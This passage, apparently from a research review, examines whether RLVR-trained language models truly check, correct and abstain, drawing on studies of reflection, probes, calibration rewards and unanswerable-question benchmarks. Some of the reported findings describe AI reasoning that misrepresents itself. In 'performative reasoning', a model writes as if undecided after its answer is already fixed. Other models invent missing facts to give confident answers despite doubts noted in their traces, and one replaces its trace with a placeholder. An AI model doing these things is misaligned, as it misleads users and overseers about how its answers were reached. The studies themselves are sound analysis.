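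*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after RLVR. The trained models did better when given few attempts per problem, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and often overtook them. In an invented example, a base model might solve each of two problems 1% of the time, and training might raise one rate to 90% and lower the other to zero. The average success rate with one attempt (pass@1) would rise from 1% to 45%, but with 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) it would fall from nearly 100% to 50%. On this view, training makes the model more reliable on problems it could already solve and may slightly reduce the range of problems it can solve.

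Critics of Yue and colleagues have mostly replied that the models had not trained for long enough, or on the right tasks. *ProRL* (2025), for instance, reports that prolonged reinforcement learning made some problems solvable that the base model had failed even with extensive sampling. Tang and colleagues think each side is right about a different stage of training. In their trillion-parameter run, pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They call the first stage discovery and the second sharpening.

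This is a sensible way to reconcile the results, but pass@1024 is a crude measure. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would find the right one about 64% of the time. Models don't guess at random, but with so many attempts, a correct answer is weak evidence of a correct solution. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem in their artificial tasks by examining each step.

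Even if Yue and colleagues' result held everywhere, it would also not show that reinforcement learning leaves self-verification unchanged. A model might learn to produce several candidate answers within one trace, test them, and keep the one that passes. It would be right far more often on a single attempt, but its pass@1024 might not change, because the base model could already have produced the right candidate somewhere in 1,024 attempts. In the pass@k figures, this would look like pure sharpening, even if the checking were entirely new.

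### Above 32 billion parameters

The origin of the word "wait" is close to settled for base models of up to 32 billion parameters trained on mathematics. In all but one of the lines of models that Kou and colleagues traced, the word came from the training data, and reinforcement learning then made it more common, left it unchanged or removed it, depending on the recipe. A rising count of "wait" is therefore evidence that a model learned to reflect from reward only if someone has also counted the word in the base model. The origin of the checking behaviour itself is less certain. Evidence from Liu and colleagues, Essential AI and Gandhi and colleagues makes it likely that models do some checking before reinforcement learning starts, and the OLMo-3 run suggests that training can then make checking both more common and better targeted.

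The evidence for larger models is incomplete. DeepSeek-V3-Base reflected before its reinforcement learning and R1-Zero reflected more, but no one has measured how well either model's reflections track its errors. The trillion-parameter result has no baseline. Running Kou and colleagues' injected-error test on DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero would be fairly simple, since Liu and colleagues have already run both models on their own machines. If d′ were near zero in the base model and high in R1-Zero, the claim that checking emerges from reinforcement learning would look much stronger.

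Newer models will be harder to test this way. All four Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues examined already write "wait" about one to two times per 1,000 tokens, and other recent base models whose pretraining included reasoning data write it more often. A zero-RL run on these models can show how reward changes the habit, but not whether reward alone would have produced it.

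## Do the checks find and fix errors?

A reasoning model often states an answer, keeps thinking, and then states an answer again. Grading each answer shows whether the thinking in between improved the answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, did this for eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 3,427 traces from each model on five mathematics benchmarks.

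The researchers had another language model find every line of a trace that stated a possible final answer. They called the text between one such answer and the next a reflection. If a trace reaches 398, then 398 again, then 408, the first reflection is confirmatory and the second is corrective. Four people checked 426 of the extracted answers and judged 94% of the extractions correct.

More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the existing answer, and the share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. The rest replaced a wrong answer with another wrong one, or a right answer with a wrong one.

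The 2% figure is the share of reflections that correct an error, not the share of errors that get corrected. Suppose a model answers 100 problems, gets 95 right at first, reflects five times on each, and fixes three of its five errors. Then 3 of its 500 reflections (0.6%) are corrective, but it has fixed 60% of its errors.

### First answers and final answers

It is more informative to compare the accuracy of the first answer in each trace with the accuracy of the last. Averaged over the five benchmarks, Kang and colleagues found that reflection added between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model, and used 17% to 48% of the tokens. The averages hide large differences between benchmarks:

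| Model and benchmark | First answer right | Final answer right | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, MATH-500 | 95.2% | 98.4% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, AIME 2024 | 89.6% | 90.0% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B, Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% |

The first row shows that checking does not seem to have lowered the MATH-500 score of DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later version of DeepSeek-R1, whereas it did lower GPT-4's scores in Huang and colleagues' tests. This is encouraging for high-stakes work, because checking can easily lower the score of a model that starts at 95%.

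Some of the gain may come from extraction errors, though, because a first answer garbled by the extractor would look like an error that the model later fixed. An extraction error rate of 6% is larger than most of the gains. The gains were small on AIME 2024, where every answer is a whole number and hard to garble, and large on MATH-500 and Olympiad Bench, where many answers are expressions.

An experiment on stopping early gives a partly independent check. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect when Qwen3-8B had stated an answer, then cut off its reasoning. This saved 30% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, which more than doubled the number of errors. The detector probably stopped some traces too soon, since accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 4.2 points even though first answers were only 0.4 points worse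 than final ones. Still, both methods suggest that late reflection adds a few points of accuracy. Kang and colleagues consider this an acceptable loss in exchange for shorter traces, which is reasonable for homework problems but less so for prescriptions.

### Why models recheck right answers

The models reflected most on the easiest problems. Magistral Small, from the French company Mistral, stated an average of 9.3 answers per reasoning trace on MATH-500 but only 3.9 on the much harder AIME 2024.

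Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a possible explanation in *The First Impression Problem*. A model may form a quick guess as soon as it reads a question, and keep reflecting if its reasoned answer differs from that guess. To measure the guess, they made models answer without reasoning, 64 times per question. They split the questions in half by how far the guesses were from the reasoned answer. Across the models and tasks they tested, reasoning traces were at least 21% longer in the half where the guesses differed more.

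This would make reflection a poor error detector on hard problems. When DeepSeek-R1 had to guess, its most common answer was right on only 3.3% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 76.7% after reasoning. If the guess is nearly always wrong, disagreeing with it is almost no evidence that the reasoned answer is wrong.

To test for cause and effect, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from a 14-billion-parameter model's input as soon as it had stated an answer, and let it continue from its own reasoning. The reasoning after that point shrank by 31% to 53%, while accuracy hardly changed. Much of the rechecking was therefore a reaction to the question, and most of what disappeared had not been helping. But a model that can't see the question also can't discover that it misread it, which might matter much more for a long patient record than for a short puzzle.

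### Training on more reflection

Kang and colleagues investigated why models learn so well from traces full of late reflection when that reflection seems to add little. They took traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and created six versions, cut off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They fine-tuned two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, on each version, keeping the total training text at 28 million tokens.

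Models trained on the longest traces scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest, though they had seen about half as many problems. But 3.75 points of that gain came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later reflection. When the traces came from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Qwen3-8B, reflection accounted for more of the gain, 1.15 points out of 3.8. Kang and colleagues suggest that extra reflection in the training traces shows the model several ways to solve the same problem.

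These traces mostly repeated right answers, so they contained few examples of correcting mistakes. Kang and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with about 6,000 problems for which they had both a trace with a correction and a trace with only confirmations. They varied the share of correcting traces from 0% to 100%. Training on more correcting traces did not consistently make the models correct themselves more often. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had just stated a wrong answer, its next answer was right 5.0% to 5.9% of the time, depending on the mixture. For the Qwen model, the range was 3.6% to 4.6%.

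Reinforcement learning produced a similar pattern. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after RLVR. In the 7-billion-parameter model, first answers improved by 7.7 points, while the contribution of later reflection rose by 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, first answers improved by 4.6 points and the contribution of reflection rose by 0.3. Both models had learned from reasoning traces before RLVR, so these results don't show whether zero-RL would have the same effect.

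### Changes of direction within a trace

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, studied a rarer event than restating an answer. They looked for "shifts", in which a model signals reconsideration and then really changes its plan, for example by giving up on one method and trying another. They used GRPO to train small models on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free a particular car. They saved versions of each model during training and collected more than a million traces. GPT-4o labelled the shifts, after a keyword filter had removed traces with no sign of reconsideration.

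They also gave the "aha moment" a formal definition. For a given problem, a saved version of the model has one if three conditions hold:

1. Every earlier version solved the problem in less than a share δ₁ of its attempts.
2. Every earlier version shifted in less than a share δ₂ of its attempts.
3. At the current version, P(correct | shift) − P(correct) > δ₃.

With eight attempts per problem, typical thresholds were one in eight or two in eight. Such events were very rare. In mathematics, with the most random sampling and the loosest thresholds, they occurred in 92 of 16,000 combinations of problem and model version.

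Shifts are rare partly because of how they are defined. A model that reconsiders regularly from the start fails the second condition, even if reconsidering helps it, and many base models already reflect before reinforcement learning. Eight attempts are also very few for testing the third condition. In one published example, only one attempt out of eight contained a shift, and it happened to be the only correct one, which counts as a gain of 87.5 points.

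The comparison of traces with and without shifts rests on far more data. These are the results for the main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All three | 7.6% | 2.57% | 16.44% |

The accuracy gap in the bottom row is misleading, because about half of it comes from differences in the mixture of tasks. The model almost never solves a Rush Hour puzzle, whether it shifts or not, and it shifts far more often there than on the other tasks. Rush Hour therefore accounts for about 83% of the traces with a shift and 41% of those without. If both groups had contained the same mixture of tasks, the gap would have been about 7 points instead of 14. In crosswords, traces with a shift were more accurate,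 but that difference was no longer statistically significant after d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro controlled for the clue and the randomness of sampling.

The 18-point gap in mathematics has a similar problem, because a model is more likely to change its plan on a hard question, which it would probably have got wrong anyway. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem and controlled for how random the sampling was, the gap shrank to 8.3 points. It was 6.2 points at the most random setting alone, with a control for the stage of training. Their appendix gives gaps of only 0.3 to 1.1 points at the other three settings, which is hard to reconcile with 8.3 for all four combined, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain.

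Even a firm estimate would not show that shifts do harm, because among attempts at the same problem, a model is more likely to need to change course in one that has already gone wrong. The data do show that a shift is a bad sign in mathematics and that these models did not usually recover after one.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report a similar gap for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, with 20.4% accuracy after a shift and 54.3% without one. I would give this little weight. Their mathematics prompt imposed a limit of 750 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 used about 2,240 tokens on the same benchmark just to reach its first answer, according to Kang and colleagues. A score of 54.3% is far below what the model can do, and under such a tight limit any change of plan uses up space needed for the solution.

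### Asking for a second pass

Prompting a second pass on every question avoids relying on which traces happen to contain a shift. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro queried their models again with the same settings, adding a cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Across 320,000 pairs of attempts, 50,574 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong.

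These counts fit directly into the accuracy formula. The model had about 216,900 wrong answers at first, so *hr* = 50,574 / 216,900 ≈ 23.3%. It had about 103,100 right ones, so *fb* = 23,500 / 103,100 ≈ 22.8%. The break-even point is 0.233 / (0.233 + 0.228), or about 51%. The same calculation for the two larger models, using smaller sets of mathematics traces, gives this:

| Model | Before | After | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Break-even |
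|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% | 37% |

The smallest model changed right answers to wrong ones at the same rate as it corrected wrong ones. Its accuracy rose because it started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. If it had started at 80% accuracy, the same rates would have lowered its accuracy to about 66%. Llama lost accuracy because it started above the level at which its corrections and new errors would cancel out. Only Qwen2.5-7B corrected wrong answers at a clearly higher rate than it changed right ones to wrong, and even that model would lose accuracy on a second pass if it started at 70%.

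It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from reconsidering. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tried several wordings of the cue, but they don't report a second attempt without one. Simply trying again would not raise average accuracy, because a fresh attempt is right as often as the first. It would change many individual answers in both directions, however, so some of the 50,574 repairs and 23,500 losses are probably due to random sampling. The net gain of 8.4 points could come from reconsideration or from the cue's instruction to think "step by step", which can improve answers by itself. A second attempt with a neutral instruction would help separate these two effects.

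The gain was larger when the model had been uncertain. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Accuracy rose from 19.7% to 35.1% in the most uncertain fifth of mathematics attempts, while it rose from 35.9% to 41.8% in the rest. They suggest using uncertainty to decide when to trigger a second pass.

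This is sensible, but the extra gain may come only from the lower starting point. If we put the same repair and spoiling rates into the formula for both groups, it predicts 33.9% for the uncertain attempts and 42.7% for the others, very close to what happened. Uncertainty helped pick out questions the model was likely to get wrong, but there is little sign that the model was much better at repairing those answers.

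### Reflection on an open-ended task

Unlike mathematics problems, which have one right answer, much professional writing has many acceptable versions, all of which must follow the same rules. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested reflection on a small task of this kind. The study asked eight leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test.

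This psychological test uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The models had to write questions like this without copying existing test items. Three language models judged the results, and a question failed if any of them found a violation. Their verdicts agreed only moderately with human graders' verdicts.

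When a question failed, the experimenters showed the model the failure, and the model explained what had gone wrong, wrote itself advice, and tried again. The models repaired about 27% of their failures, which raised the average share of valid questions from 23.0% to 44.1%. The experimenters flagged the failures and left valid questions alone, so *f* was zero and the score could not fall.

The repair rate depended heavily on how open-ended the task was. When the models could look for existing trick questions to reuse, they repaired about 44% of the failures. When they had to invent questions, they repaired only about 13%, slightly less than the 17% success rate of their first attempts. In that case, reflecting on a known failure was no better than starting afresh, although the failed questions may have come from harder versions of the task.

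Among the retries that failed again, 85.4% broke the same rule as the first attempt. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that chance alone would give 74.7%, because a few faults were much more common than others. In one case, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads spreading over a lake and wrongly reasoned that it was not part of the test. On the retry, it made the same argument and submitted the same riddle.

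A plain request to retry did about as well as two of the three kinds of written reflection, and only a full explanation of the error did better on average. The reasoning models had no advantage over the others. These models are now well over a year old, and newer ones may do better. But the models often broke a rule again even when the failed question had been identified and they could state the rule, a problem that better error detection would not solve.

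### Does the reasoning affect the answer?

A check can only fix an error if the model's answer depends on what it has written. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this for whole traces. They cut a trace off after *k* of its *T* tokens, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability *p*ₖ that it gave the same final answer as before. Their measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is

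CIR = (1/*T*) × Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T), summed over *k* = 1 to *T*

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If a model is already 95% likely to give its final answer after reading only the question, and stays there throughout, its CIR is zero. It had settled on the answer before it wrote any reasoning.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 types of puzzle. During training, CIR fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. Another model's ability to work out the answer from the trace alone fell on 17. On puzzles where both measures ended low, a copy of the model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well. In the clearest case, a Llama model of similar size shortened its entire trace on one logic puzzle to "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt.

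A rising score under RLVR doesn't guarantee that the reasoning produced it. Whether it did depends on whether the task needs reasoning. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from 11% to 56% and CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51. The puzzles where CIR fell were often ones a small model could learn to answer directly.

The decline was also fairly easy to prevent. Yu and colleagues took eight puzzles where CIR had ended near zero and fine-tuned the model on 64 worked examples from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. CIR then reached about 0.4. Adding CIR to the reward also raised CIR, without worked examples and with little effect on accuracy.

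CIR doesn't measure checking, and it would undervalue a good check. Every token after the model settles on an answer contributes zero, so a long, careful confirmation of a right answer lowers the average.

### What the sceptical results leave out

Kang and colleagues' method counts text as reflection only if it follows a complete answer. If a model writes 17 × 24 = 398 and corrects the error before finishing the problem, the method treats the correction as part of the first try. DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote an average of about 7,200 tokens before its first answer and 3,100 after it, so it had ample opportunity to make such corrections. The 7.7-point improvement in first answers after reinforcement learning could therefore partly reflect better checking before the first answer. Kou and colleagues' injected-error test suggests that it might in at least one model.

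A check that rarely changes an answer can also be worth having, as with the 67% reduction in errors on MATH-500. The evidence is mixed on whether checks matter most on hard problems, where there is more to get wrong. Yu and colleagues found that reasoning became more important on hard mathematics, but in Kang and colleagues' data late reflection added an average of only 0.6 points on AIME 2024, compared with about 6 on Olympiad Bench. A model that has misunderstood a hard problem may repeat the misunderstanding when it checks its answer.

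The objection that the models were too small applies more to some of these studies than to others. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and Yu and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion, which are very small by current standards. But the finding that most reflections are confirmatory held even for DeepSeek-R1-0528, which has 685 billion parameters. Small models may also notice errors without writing about them, which researchers can study by examining the models' internal states.

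The largest gap in the evidence concerns the checks a model makes before its first answer. Researchers could test these by removing them one at a time from a large model's reasoning traces, letting the model continue, and counting how many more of its first answers are wrong.

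## Do models know when they are wrong?

A model's internal state may contain signs that its answer is wrong even when its reasoning trace shows no doubt. The trace may also contain "wait" without any change in that internal state. A model that has no internal sign of its error needs better evidence or an external verifier, whereas a model that has one but doesn't act on it needs different training.

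### Reading correctness from activations

As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, or hidden states. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from these numbers. Training the probe doesn't change the model, and the model never receives the probe's output. If a probe can predict whether an answer is right, the activations contain information about correctness, but the model may not use it.

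Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split the traces of six open reasoning models wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" suggested a new line of reasoning. Another language model extracted and graded the answer in each piece. The researchers then trained probes to predict whether that answer was correct, using the reasoning model's activations at the last token of the piece.

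A probe's AUC is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces, AUC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on a set of logic puzzles. The probes were also fairly well calibrated: when a probe gave answers an 80% chance of being right, roughly 80% of them were. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was mostly below 10 percentage points.

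The MATH probe for this model peaked at 79% accuracy, only slightly better than always predicting "right", since about 77% of the answers it classified were right. The AUC is more informative here because favouring the more common outcome doesn't raise it.

A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a similar model without the reasoning training, did much worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long traces strengthens the information about correctness. That may be true, but the two probes also had different amounts of training data. The ordinary model produced one answer per problem, so its probe had at most 1,000 training examples, while the reasoning model's traces supplied 6,259. And because the reasoning model had learned by imitation, the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning does.

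Zhang and colleagues also used the MATH probe to stop the reasoning as soon as an answer scored above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, this saved 19% of the tokens and left accuracy at 88.6%. At 0.85, it saved 24% and accuracy was 88.2%. Kang and colleagues' answer detector saved slightly more but reduced accuracy far more, although it was tested on a different model and mixture of benchmarks. So the activations contain a usable signal for when to stop, but the model often keeps reasoning past that point.

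For professional work, it matters most whether a probe trained where answers are easy to grade still works elsewhere. A probe trained on the logic puzzles ranked mathematics answers reasonably well, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.81, but its confidence was off by 17 to 31 points. Probes trained on GSM8K and MATH had AUCs of only 0.56 and 0.63 on the logic puzzles. Someone who used such a probe in a new field might get a rough ranking of answers, but couldn't rely on its estimate that an answer was 90% likely to be right.

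### Correctness or difficulty?

A probe can score well without detecting anything about a particular answer. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions with 95% accuracy and 100 hard ones with 45% accuracy, and a probe detects only whether a question is easy. The 140 right answers include 95 to easy questions, and the 60 wrong answers include 55 to hard ones. If we pair a random right answer with a random wrong one, the probability that the right answer is to an easy question and the wrong one to a hard question is (95/140) × (55/60) ≈ 0.62. The probe ranks all of these pairs correctly. In another 35% of pairs, both questions are equally difficult, so the probe ranks half of them correctly by chance. Its AUC is therefore about 0.62 + 0.18 = 0.80, close to the figures for mathematics above.

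The early-stopping result doesn't rule out the possibility that the probe only recognises easy problems. Zhang and colleagues' probe beat a rule that stopped after the same number of answers on every problem, by up to five points for the same number of tokens. A probe that only recognised easy problems would also beat that rule, because it would stop early on those and let the model continue on hard ones.

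Kirin (2026) tested the difficulty explanation directly in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. The study used Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The main task was a set of artificial logic questions, and the probe read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, from attempts that had not yet stated an answer. The probe's AUC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a measure based on the probabilities the model had assigned to the words it wrote.

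Most of that advantage disappeared in a second experiment with 1,164 new questions, in which Kirin added some facts about each question, such as the length of its proof, to the simpler measure. The simpler measure then had an AUC of 0.681, against 0.683 for the probe. Combining the two gave 0.734, a gain small enough that it could have been due to chance.

Kirin then compared pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong. Because the question's difficulty is the same for both answers, a probe that detected only difficulty would pick the right one half the time. This probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%), which is good evidence that it was detecting something about the particular attempt.

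The probe may have detected how soon an attempt reached its final answer rather than whether the attempt was correct. In most pairs the wrong attempt reached its final answer sooner, and the probe was right in 76% of those pairs. It was right in only 52% of the rest. A simple text classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so the signal was visible in the text itself. The probe picked the right answer in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and 57% on a sister model, and neither result is clearly different from chance.

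These tests cover only the opening of one small model's reasoning, whereas Zhang and colleagues applied their probes to finished answers, where more information should be available. Many traces in their data contain both right and wrong answers to the same problem, so the same comparison would be easy to run on them. Until someone runs it, it is unclear how much of an AUC of 0.84 reflects self-knowledge and how much reflects the difficulty of the problem.

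Kirin's results also show that a probe can help detect wrong answers without helping the model avoid them. Using a probe to choose which 30% of finished answers to withhold raised accuracy on the rest by 4.2 points. Every attempt to use the probe's signal to make the model write better answers failed, including pushing the model's activations in the direction the probe had learned.

### Does written doubt match internal doubt?

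Probes can also test whether a "wait" in a trace corresponds to a change inside the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer to multiple-choice questions. Predicting the final answer is different from predicting whether it is correct, because a model can be settled on a wrong answer. The study used GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, and a version of DeepSeek-R1.

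At each point in a trace, Boppana and colleagues compared the probe's prediction with that of a second language model, which was used to judge whether the text so far indicated an answer. If the probe can predict the answer long before the second model can, the reasoning model is still writing as though undecided after its answer is effectively settled. They call this performative reasoning.

Performative reasoning was common on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge that mostly requires recall. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked about the term "New World Order", for example, the probe predicted its final choice with over 90% confidence from the start, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader of DeepSeek-R1's traces improved at nearly the same rate, so the reasoning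 there seems to have been necessary. The contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, which showed some performative reasoning on the science questions too.

This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that models recheck most on easy problems. But some of the written reconsideration was genuine. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, Boppana and colleagues found backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations in 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout, compared with 4.5% in the other traces.

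Boppana and colleagues conclude that such remarks appear "almost exclusively" where the model's internal belief shifts, but their rates support a weaker claim. About 41% of the traces were confident throughout, and if all traces were equally long, nearly a quarter of the remarks would have come from those confident traces.

The timing of the remarks is even harder to interpret. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU questions, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a sharp change in the probe's prediction as elsewhere, but this was not true on the science questions. In GPT-OSS the remarks tended to come before the change, possibly because writing the doubt helped to cause it. The patterns also shifted when Boppana and colleagues used a window other than ten steps. A "wait" is therefore modest evidence that a model was uncertain somewhere in the trace, but poor evidence that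 it changed its mind at that point.

For a doctor or lawyer reading a model's reasoning trace, the absence of doubt is probably the greater problem. A model that is confidently wrong has no internal uncertainty to express, and a probe that tracks its belief would also show high confidence.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

Most users cannot inspect a model's activations, so they depend on the model to state its confidence or abstain. Ordinary RLVR does little to encourage either. Suppose a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.2 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

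When wrong answers and abstentions earn the same reward, GRPO discourages abstaining. In a group of eight attempts at one question, with one lucky guess, five wrong guesses and two abstentions, the lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven attempts each get −0.38. Training therefore discourages an honest "I don't know" as much as a made-up answer. The average advantage of the six guesses is still positive, at about +0.13.

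A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *c* and an abstention costs nothing, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*, so it pays only when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

With a penalty of 0.25, the 20% guess breaks even. With a penalty of 9, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. This suits work where a mistake is much worse than a referral to a colleague, but someone has to choose the penalty *c*, and the right value is different for a drug dose than for a book recommendation.

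### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid having to choose a penalty by asking the model for a number. Under their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is

*R* = *C* − (*q* − *C*)²

where *C* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to grade predictions. For the 20% guess, it works out like this:

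| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.60 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| 20% | 0.36 | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states a probability of *q*, the average reward is 2*pq* − *q*². This is highest when *q* = *p*, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The average reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

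Other ways of scoring confidence can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest guess. Under the logarithmic score, another common choice, an honest guess at 20% confidence would earn about −0.30 on average, while an answer the model knew to be wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, would earn 0.

RLCR gives the user a confidence score to base decisions on, such as sending every answer below 90% to a human expert. It does not encourage the model to abstain, since a guess with an accurate stated confidence of 20% still earns a reward of 0.04 on average.

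Damani and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of those paragraphs so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
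| Ordinary RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. RLCR nearly eliminated it on HotpotQA and lost less than one point of accuracy. On six other tests, covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics, ordinary RLVR worsened the model's calibration, while RLCR roughly halved the base model's error, to an average of 21 points. That gap is still large, and a model that is right 69% of the time when it states 90% confidence would be dangerous in a clinic.

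After ordinary RLVR, the model's stated confidence on HotpotQA had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR raised this to 0.69. Damani and colleagues also trained a simple probe on the RLVR model's activations, but its AUC was only 0.55. That is far below the figures Zhang and colleagues report for mathematics, which suggests that activations may contain much less information about correctness when a question is hard because evidence is missing. The comparison is rough because the models and probes also differ.

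### Questions that have no answer

However capable a model is, it should abstain from answering some questions. If a vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and the owner asks how much to give, nobody can answer without the dog's weight. This example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which combines 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack a necessary fact, while others rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training, or have no agreed answer. Declining, asking for clarification and pointing out the problem all count as abstention.

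Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even on mathematics and science questions that were missing crucial information, although their training had emphasised those subjects. Giving one of them, s1.1, more tokens for reasoning made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

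Both reasoning models had learned from example traces, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward. The evidence about reward comes from Tülu 3, whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The model abstained less often after the RLVR stage, as would be expected when only a correct answer earns reward.

The traces often contained doubts that were missing from the final answers. A model might write that a quantity was missing, then invent a value and give a definite result. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model, with little increase in unnecessary abstention. The models did worst on MediQ, a set of medical questions, where they hardly ever abstained when they should have.

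The benchmark has limits. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The reasoning models had only 4,000 tokens to think before answering. All the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

A follow-up, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one that studied R1-Zero), connects abstention with probes. It tested five reasoning models on unanswerable mathematics problems. The prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" in such cases. The models did so on only 17% to 54% of the problems, and the larger models did so more often.

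The models failed in two ways. Sometimes a model made up the missing information and solved the resulting problem. Sometimes it repeated its reasoning until it reached the 10,000-token limit, often after noting that the problem couldn't be solved. When the researchers interrupted these repetitive traces at a "wait" and demanded an answer, in more than half the cases the models correctly said "I don't know" at some point.

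Probes on the models' activations usually distinguished solvable problems from unsolvable ones with over 80% accuracy by the end of the trace. Liu and colleagues then built a system that monitored this signal and steered the model towards abstaining when the signal was strong. Abstention on the unsolvable problems rose from 17% to 61% in the weakest model and from 54% to 78% in the strongest. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 points.

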